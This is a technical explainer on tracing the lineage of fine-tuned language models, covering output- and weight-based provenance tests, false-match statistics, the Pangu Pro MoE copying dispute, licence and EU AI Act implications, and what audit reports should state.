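Here δ₁ is the largest deviation, δ₂ the second largest and δ_min the lowest. The score is high only when exactly one task stands out.

Suppose R is a known root, A is R fine-tuned on maths problems, and B is A fine-tuned on summaries. Their average log-probabilities are:

| Model | Maths | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| R | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| A | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| B | −1.0 | −1.5 |

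From R to A, the deviations are 0.6 and 0, so the score is 0.6. From A to B, they are −0.1 and 0.5, so the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. From R to B, both tasks improved by 0.5, so the score is 0. From B to A, the deviations are 0.1 and −0.5, so the score is −0.4.

TRACE-Edge, the main version of the method, selects the tree with the highest total. The chain R → A → B totals 1.0. Making A and B both children of R gives 0.6, and R → B → A gives −0.4, so the method finds the true history.

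The result depends on B retaining the effect of its maths training. If B's maths value had fallen back to −1.5, the score from A to B would be −0.1 and the score from R to B would be 0.5. The tree with A and B as siblings would then have the highest total, 1.1.

Another version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model beats the root by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, A's list contains maths, and B's contains maths and summaries. A model's parent should be the one with the same list minus one task.

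### Accuracy on 25 trees

Ogawa and colleagues built five kinds of tree and trained each with five random seeds. The roots were two Llama models and one Qwen model, and the fine-tunes used rank-8 LoRA. The investigator had 100 examples for each of seven tasks. Depending on the condition, these came either from the actual training data or from parts of the same datasets that were not used in training.

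For comparison, the researchers built trees by linking the models that most often agreed on the next token, then directed the links away from the known root. The figures are the share of models assigned the correct parent.

| Method | Training examples | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| Output similarity | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Every model attached to the root | 0.317 | 0.317 |

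With the training examples, both versions of TRACE clearly beat output similarity. TRACE-Set did best, but the researchers chose its threshold using other trees with known histories. An auditor without such trees may get worse results with TRACE-Set. TRACE-Edge avoids this problem because it has no setting to choose.

With held-out examples, TRACE-Edge's advantage nearly disappears. Its lead of 0.05 is small compared with the standard deviation between trees, which was about 0.2. On the trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B, it found 23% of parents, fewer than the 33% found by attaching every model to the root.

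The loss comes mostly from inherited tasks. Models still showed an improvement on their ancestors' tasks in 22 of 24 cases when tested with the training examples, but in only 11 of 24 with held-out examples. What a child model inherits from its parent seems to be largely a memory of particular examples, with less general skill at the task than one might expect.

The results also depend on the kind of fine-tuning. In a small extra test with full fine-tuning, both versions of TRACE found every parent when they used the training examples. With held-out examples, output similarity found 87% of parents, compared with 50% for TRACE-Edge and 33% for TRACE-Set.

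Weights are still much better evidence when they are available. Weight distance found every link in these same trees, and the direction of each link follows from the known root.

TRACE also requires the investigator to know the root and every task used in the tree, and the collection must contain every model. Each model must have one parent and one fine-tuning task, which rules out merges. When the researchers instead estimated the root by choosing the model whose fit varied least between tasks, they were right for 22 of 25 trees with training examples and 15 of 25 with held-out examples. TRACE-Edge's accuracy then fell to 0.710 and 0.475, respectively.

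These conditions suit a company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model, supplies the training data and wants to check which model the contractor started from. They are a poor fit for an unknown commercial model. An API that reports probabilities only for text the model has generated does not provide enough access.

### Tests that need only outputs

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether a suspect model derives from a particular candidate. The test gives both models the same random prompts and counts how often their next tokens match. It then makes the same count between the suspect and control models, which have similar abilities but are not ancestors of the suspect. It reports a derivation only if the candidate matches the suspect significantly more often than every control does, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

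Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 450 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 380. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. The result shows that the suspect's outputs are closer to the candidate's than to the control's. Similar training data could also explain the gap, so the result does not give the probability that the suspect inherited weights.

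On two collections with more than 600 Hugging Face models in total, 90–95% of the derivations the test flagged were real, and it found 80–90% of all real ones. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other. On the collection of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of real derivations found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of flagged derivations that were real from 95% to 92%. A larger sample also detects weak similarities unrelated to descent.

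The choice of controls matters more. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which included specialised models for medicine and code. Two coding models may agree often because both write code, so a suspect coding model needs other coding models as controls.

*TokenPrint* ranks possible parents by comparing the models' 20 most likely tokens after each of 250 prompts. In a test on five R1 distillations with 33 candidates each, the true base was always in the top two but came first only once. In two of the other four cases, the model ranked above it was the instruction-tuned version of the same base. When the researchers removed the true base from the list, a relative from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. A high rank is therefore more reliable evidence of a model's family than of its exact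 parent.

The main version of TokenPrint reads internal values and requires the weights. Another version uses only the final output and works with as few as five top tokens. It ranked a pair of models from the same lineage group above a pair from different groups 87% of the time.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of candidate parents instead of a single one, to account for uncertainty about the exact parent. The method repeatedly tests whether any remaining candidate is unusually similar to the target, adds it to the set if so, and stops when none stands out. The set is meant to contain all the true sources with a chosen probability.

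Other methods compare many models at once. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a technique from population genetics. It samples 32 short continuations of each of 128 prompts from each model and compares how often two models produce the same ones. Neighbour joining, a standard algorithm, then turns the distances between models into a tree. On 111 open and 45 closed models, the branches largely matched known model families.

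The diagram differs from a model tree because neighbour joining places every model at the tip of a branch and treats the branching points as extinct ancestors. This suits species, but it puts Mistral-7B at a tip even when its own fine-tunes are in the diagram. The position of the root is also unreliable. For five Mistral descendants, prompts about mathematics gave the correct rooted tree, while prompts about code gave the right branches but the wrong root. OPT, Pythia and a Falcon model appeared close together, apparently because all three were trained on versions of the same web data.

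Wu and colleagues compare the meaning of longer answers. They collect a model's responses to 600 prompts, convert each response into an embedding, and compress the embeddings into one short list of numbers, which they call the model's "DNA". A classifier then predicts whether two models are related. With the best embedding model, it ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 99.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a classifier based on PhyloLM's distances.

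The test was fairly easy. The researchers used 83 documented pairs and 83 random pairs from a pool of 305 models by 153 organisations, so few of the random pairs are likely to have been similar competing models trained on the same data. The distance is also a poor measure of how much training separates two models. Fine-tuning a Llama model on ten maths problems moved its DNA by 0.69, while 10,000 problems moved it by only 0.80.

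Wu and colleagues also draw an evolutionary tree and place its root halfway along the longest path between two models. This is reasonable only if all families change at about the same speed, but they conclude that Qwen and Gemma changed faster than Llama. Release dates or other records should determine the direction of time in such a tree.

None of this work shows that output tests withstand deliberate evasion. Nikolić and colleagues mainly consider a developer who does not know how the test works. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs the candidate's token probabilities but only written answers from the suspect. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to detect the test prompts or change its responses.

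### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor has | Suitable method | Strongest conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of two models | A lineage test with a valid p-value | The models share ancestry in their weights | Which came first, and whether a model between them is missing |
| Weights of a complete family and a known root | Weight distance | The likely parent of each model | Merges, which need a separate test |
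| Weights of a suspected merge and its possible parents | Fitting a weighted sum, or testing block by block | Which candidates contributed weights | The exact shares, if training continued after the merge |
| Probabilities for supplied text, the training examples, a known root and a complete family | TRACE | A probable family tree, with about three quarters or more of the parents right in tests | Unknown tasks, missing models and merges |
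| The same, but with held-out examples | TRACE or output similarity | A tentative tree, with about half the parents right in tests on LoRA models | Most individual arrows |
| Next tokens from the suspect, the candidate and good controls | Model Provenance Testing | The suspect is closer to the candidate than to any control, which makes derivation likely | Distillation and shared training data as other explanations |
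| Top tokens from the suspect and a list of candidates | The output version of TokenPrint | A shortlist that probably includes the right family | The exact parent, and whether it is on the list at all |
| Written answers only | LLM DNA or PhyloLM | The suspect behaves like a particular family | Whether it inherited any weights, and the direction of descent |

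## Using lineage evidence in model repositories, audits and disputes

A host such as Hugging Face stores the weights and upload date of every public model it hosts, so it could run lineage tests across the whole collection. An auditor more often starts with a dispute over one suspect model and a few possible parents. Both have to decide whether a match justifies a label on the model's page, a private question to its developer or a public accusation.

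### What the public record leaves out

In their 2025 atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million models on Hugging Face, with over 100,000 added each month. Fewer than 30% had a parent model listed, and only 8% had licence details. By July 2026 the site had 2.9 million repositories, according to Bin Adil and Aamir.

It is less clear how well documented the larger collection is. The atlas paper reports that 60% of models have no documentation at all, and its figure for parents implies that more than 70% have no parent listed. Bin Adil and Aamir cite this research but give the share without documented parentage as over 60%. No newer count appears to exist. Some of the models with no parent listed were trained from scratch, so the share of real omissions is lower and unknown.

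Hugging Face draws a "model tree" on each model's page from what uploaders enter in the base_model field. The tree shows the declared parent and counts the declared fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies. The site does not compare weights to build the tree, so it shows the wrong parent if the uploader names the wrong one, and a model is missing from its parent's tree if the uploader leaves the field blank.

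Checking these entries against the weights would require little data or time. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. At that speed, five computers running continuously could scan 100,000 models a month. The tool compares each model with 37 known bases. It reports a conflict only when the weights contradict an uploader's explicit claim, so it does not flag blank fields.

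Hosts could check declared merges in the same way. The creator of one merge, Monarch-7B, reported combining three models in proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and modelDNA estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, modelDNA did not certify the model as a merge. Two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise, so the fit was not much better than an unrelated second parent can produce by chance.

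A "no match" result does not rule out that a model was derived from another. The tool cannot yet align models of different depths, so it returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

### False matches in a large collection

A test that is right about most pairs can still be wrong about most of its matches. With a cut-off of 0.9, the spectral fingerprint of He and colleagues found 90% of related pairs and wrongly matched 4.44% of unrelated ones. Suppose a host uses it to compare one base model with 100 descendants and 10,000 unrelated models:

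- true matches: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false matches: 10,000 × 0.0444 = 444
- share of matches that are right: 90 / (90 + 444) = 17%

The same arithmetic works for any starting point if written in odds:

odds after a match = odds before × (share of related pairs found / share of unrelated pairs matched)

For this fingerprint the ratio is 0.90/0.0444, or about 20. In the host's collection the odds before the test are 1 to 100, so a match raises them only to about 1 to 5. If an auditor already has good reason to think a relationship is as likely as not, the same match raises the probability to 95%. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing how the investigator came to test that pair.

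The 4.44% figure is uncertain because it comes from 4 errors in 90 pairs. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 11%, or 120 to 1,100 false matches in the example. The real uncertainty is larger because He and colleagues drew all their pairs from 25 models. They list false matches in large registries as a question for further study.

A test with no observed errors has the same problem. modelDNA made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.8%. At 2.8%, comparing one model with 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 280 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir say their perfect score should be read as "no errors at this scale".

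Searching for an unknown parent further increases the number of false matches. If a host compared an independent model with 37 possible bases at a false-match rate of 4.44%, it should expect about 1.6 false matches for that model alone.

### Screening, testing and review

A host can keep the speed of a cheap fingerprint without accepting its errors by treating each match only as a reason to run a better test:

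1. Screen the whole collection with a cheap fingerprint.
2. Test every match with a method that gives a valid p-value, at a threshold fixed in advance.
3. Check the remaining matches against records, ask the developers about them and have a person review the evidence before publishing anything.

The table continues the example with 10,100 models, on the assumption that the second test confirms all 90 true matches. Row matching confirmed all 69 related Llama pairs in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

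| Second test | True matches left | False matches expected | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 444 | 17% |
| p-value threshold of 1/8 | 90 | 56 | 62% |
| p-value threshold of 0.01 | 90 | 4 | 95% |
| p-value threshold of one in a million | 90 | 0.0004 | Over 99.9% |

The threshold of 1/8 is the lowest possible with the seven independent models that Thakur and Khoury used. A test with 99 reordered copies allows a threshold of 0.01, and row matching allows far lower ones.

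The choice of screen affects whether the second p-value is valid. A p-value from row matching assumes that the hidden units of independent models are in random order. The spectral fingerprint is the same for every order, so choosing models by their fingerprints leaves the order random and the p-value correct. Plain weight cosine depends on the order, so a screen based on it would favour independent models whose units happened to line up well, and their p-values would be too low.

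A model that passes the screen but fails row matching needs further testing, because someone may have reordered its hidden units. Activation matching is a suitable next test. Bin Adil and Aamir treat low direct similarity combined with high similarity on measures that ignore order as a warning sign in itself. Comparing models of different shapes requires a method other than row matching from the start.

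Early checkpoints are especially useful in the final review because a model trained from scratch begins with random weights, so its first checkpoints should show no trace of the alleged parent. Training logs, file dates and purchase records for computing time can also support the developer's account, though an investigator has to consider whether someone could have faked them later.

The cut-off should also depend on how the matches will be used. False matches do the most harm when a match will be the basis for a public accusation. In a search for every descendant of a model with a dangerous flaw, the missed 10% matter more, and a host can accept many false matches if the only consequence is an extra safety test.

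### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. It uses a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward parts and uses only a few of them for each token. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had "upcycled" the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, meaning that it had copied Qwen's weights into a mixture-of-experts design and trained the result further.

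The paper, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, used a very simple statistic. For each of the four attention matrices in every layer, they computed the standard deviation of the weights. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread of the weights changes with depth. They rescaled each curve to remove differences in overall size and correlated it with the same curve from the other model:

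| Attention matrix | Correlation, Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the twelve models Yoon and colleagues compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward matrices of the two disputed models also had similar curves. As a check, the team looked at a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and found that the curves had survived the conversion.

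The group also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on July 5, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to a Reuters report carried by The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab said that it had made key innovations in the architecture and that this was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab said its code referred to other open-source work in line with the relevant standards.

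Some of this reply is irrelevant to whether the weights were copied. Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), the model's technical report, describes a design that groups the experts to spread work more evenly across chips. A model with an entirely new design could still contain copied weights. The copyright notice is equally weak evidence that Huawei copied them. It suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which open-source licences commonly allow, but a developer can run independently trained weights with borrowed code.

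Critics reasonably objected that standard deviations were not enough to prove copying. Suppose the weights in three successive layers have standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in one model and 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020 in another. The correlation is 1, but this shows only that both curves rise steadily. Separately trained models could have similar curves because their developers used similar designs and settings. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 was only slightly above the top of that range. Yoon and colleagues also had no measured false-match rate for their statistic, and twelve models are too few to provide one.

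The group's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder noted that an archived copy was still available. A former employee also claimed that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen, according to a Chinese news item listed in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Because the weights of both models were public, other researchers could examine them with different methods. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), a study of fingerprints made from singular values, compared products of attention matrices that stay the same when the weights are reordered or rescaled. It found that Pangu was closest to Qwen2.5-14B and one of its fine-tunes, and had negligible similarity to unrelated models. The paper called this a potential connection that needed further evidence.

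The strongest evidence comes from *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025), which takes the 101,486 tokens shared by two models' vocabularies and finds the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. This rotation should be random if the models are independent. If one model came from the other, it should be close to no rotation, or to a reordering of the coordinates if someone had shuffled them.

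They scored the closeness to a reordering by adding up the entries of the rotation that the best reordering picks out. With n coordinates, the highest possible score is n. If the models are independent, the probability of a score of c or more is at most roughly

p = n! × exp(−c²/2)

For any single reordering, the score of a random rotation approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives the exponential term. The factor n! accounts for searching every possible reordering. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have 5,120 coordinates, and the pair scored 3,862, about 75% of the maximum, which gives a p-value below 10^(−3,000,000). The attention and feed-forward matrices gave similar results.

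Zhang and Goldstein describe their formula as coarse, so the exact exponent means little, but their controls are more informative. They found no significant relationship between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They also trained four small models from two sets of initial weights on two datasets, and the method linked only the models that shared initial weights. Similar training data therefore seems unlikely to explain the Pangu result.

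They concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B, and their analysis supports that conclusion far better than the original correlation did. The best match was a reordering of the model's coordinates, which ordinary training does not produce. If the analysis is right, someone rearranged them, but the weights cannot show who did it or why.

No court or independent review appears to have ruled on the dispute, and Huawei does not appear to have withdrawn its denial. If Huawei kept early checkpoints from Pangu's pre-training, they would be the most direct way to test its account.

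### What a match proves

A valid lineage test can show that two models' weights share ancestry. To support an accusation of wrongful copying, the accuser also has to show which model came first, that the suspect model's weights did not come from a common ancestor, and that its developer had no right to use the weights as it did.

Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months before Pangu Pro MoE, so it is implausible that Qwen was derived from Pangu. The release order does not rule out an unreleased ancestor of both, although nobody seems to have suggested one.

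Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and distribute the result, even commercially, if they include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. If Huawei reused the weights, the licence would have allowed the reuse itself. The remaining questions would be whether Huawei gave the required notices and whether its public account of the training was true.

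A match is even weaker evidence of ownership. The developer of the parent model may have built it from someone else's weights, and many countries have not settled whether copyright protects weights. A contract may still bind a customer who agreed to its terms.

Other kinds of evidence can greatly strengthen an accusation. In June 2024, developers accused the team behind Llama3-V of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Zhang and Goldstein recount that one test used images of rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, which a model was unlikely to read correctly unless it had learned from the same unusual data. Such a test can reveal copied behaviour without access to the weights, but it works only if the accuser has material that nobody else trained on.

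### Licence terms that pass to derivatives

Some model licences impose conditions on every derivative. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". The name of a model made with Llama must also begin with "Llama".

A host could use lineage tests to find models that appear to descend from Llama but have a different licence label, then ask the uploaders to correct or explain it. The host first needs to know which model descends from which, because a parent is not subject to its children's licence terms. Merges need particular care because they may be subject to the licences of several parents, including one whose share is too small for a test to detect.

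The naming rule in Meta's licence also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. A weight test will not link such a model to Llama if its training started from random weights.

### Tracing a flaw found in a parent

When researchers find a bias or security flaw in a widely used model, a family tree shows which other models to check. Horwitz and colleagues suggest passing warnings about known bias down the tree. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks often carry over from parents to fine-tunes, which supports doing the same for security flaws.

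Descent from a flawed model is a reason to test for the same flaw, but it does not prove the flaw is present, because further training may have removed it or hidden it from ordinary tests. A distilled student can also pick up a flaw from its teacher's outputs, so the search should include models that were trained on the flawed model's outputs but did not inherit its weights.

Some inspection methods subtract the base weights from a fine-tuned model to see what fine-tuning changed, so they need the right base. If an auditor subtracts version 0.1 of Mistral-7B from a fine-tune of version 0.3, the result mixes the fine-tuning changes with those Mistral AI made between the two versions, and a suspicious pattern could come from either. This mistake is easy to make because the two versions are very similar. If the true base was never released, an auditor with enough merged LoRA fine-tunes of it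 may be able to recover its weights before subtracting them.

### Who counts as the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. As an indicative rule, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

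If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most models, and a third of 10²⁵ if the Act classes the original model as having systemic risk.

Two descendants of Llama 2 illustrate the threshold. CodeLlama's further training used 500 billion tokens, 25% of Llama 2's 2 trillion. Llemma started from CodeLlama and added 200 billion more, for a total of about 700 billion since Llama 2, or 35%. For models of the same size, computing power is roughly proportional to tokens, so a company that trained on all 700 billion tokens itself would cross the threshold, but one that trained on only the first 500 billion would not. This comparison only illustrates scale, because training Llama-2-7B took about 8 × 10²² operations, slightly less than the 10²³ at which the guidelines normally begin to treat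 a model as general-purpose.

A lineage test can identify the original model, which sets the figure to compare the modification's computing power against. The test cannot measure that computing power, because the distance between two sets of weights also depends on the learning rate, the data and the training method. An auditor needs training records to determine how much was used.

Lineage evidence can also expose false documentation. A company that claims to have trained a model from scratch has to describe all of its training data. If the weights came from another developer's model, that description leaves out the data the other developer used. The Commission may revise its thresholds, so an audit should name the version of the guidelines it applied.

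### What an audit report should state

Bin Adil and Aamir word their tool's findings as "weights are statistically consistent with derivation from X" and print the scores of unrelated models beside every result. An audit report should be at least as careful, and should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the work:

1. **The files.** Give the exact version, cryptographic hash, numerical precision and source of every model examined.
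2. **The question.** Say whether the audit concerns shared ancestry, the direct parent or a breach of particular terms.
3. **The search.** Explain why the auditor suspected this pair, and list every model and method tried, including those that found nothing.
4. **The test.** Name the method and its settings, and say whether the auditor fixed the cut-off before seeing the result.
5. **The comparison.** Give the scores of independent models with a similar design and of known relatives. If there is a p-value, state its assumptions, the lowest value the test could have returned and any correction for repeated testing.
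6. **Possible disguise.** Say whether the auditor checked for reordered units, removed layers and merging.
7. **The direction.** Present the evidence for which model came first separately from the evidence that they are related.
8. **Other explanations.** Consider an unreleased common ancestor, permitted reuse and, if the evidence comes from behaviour, distillation or shared training data.
9. **The developer's reply.** Include it in full, with any records supplied and any requests refused.
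10. **The conclusion.** State how confident the auditor is and what evidence would change that. Leave ownership and breach of licence to a separate legal assessment.
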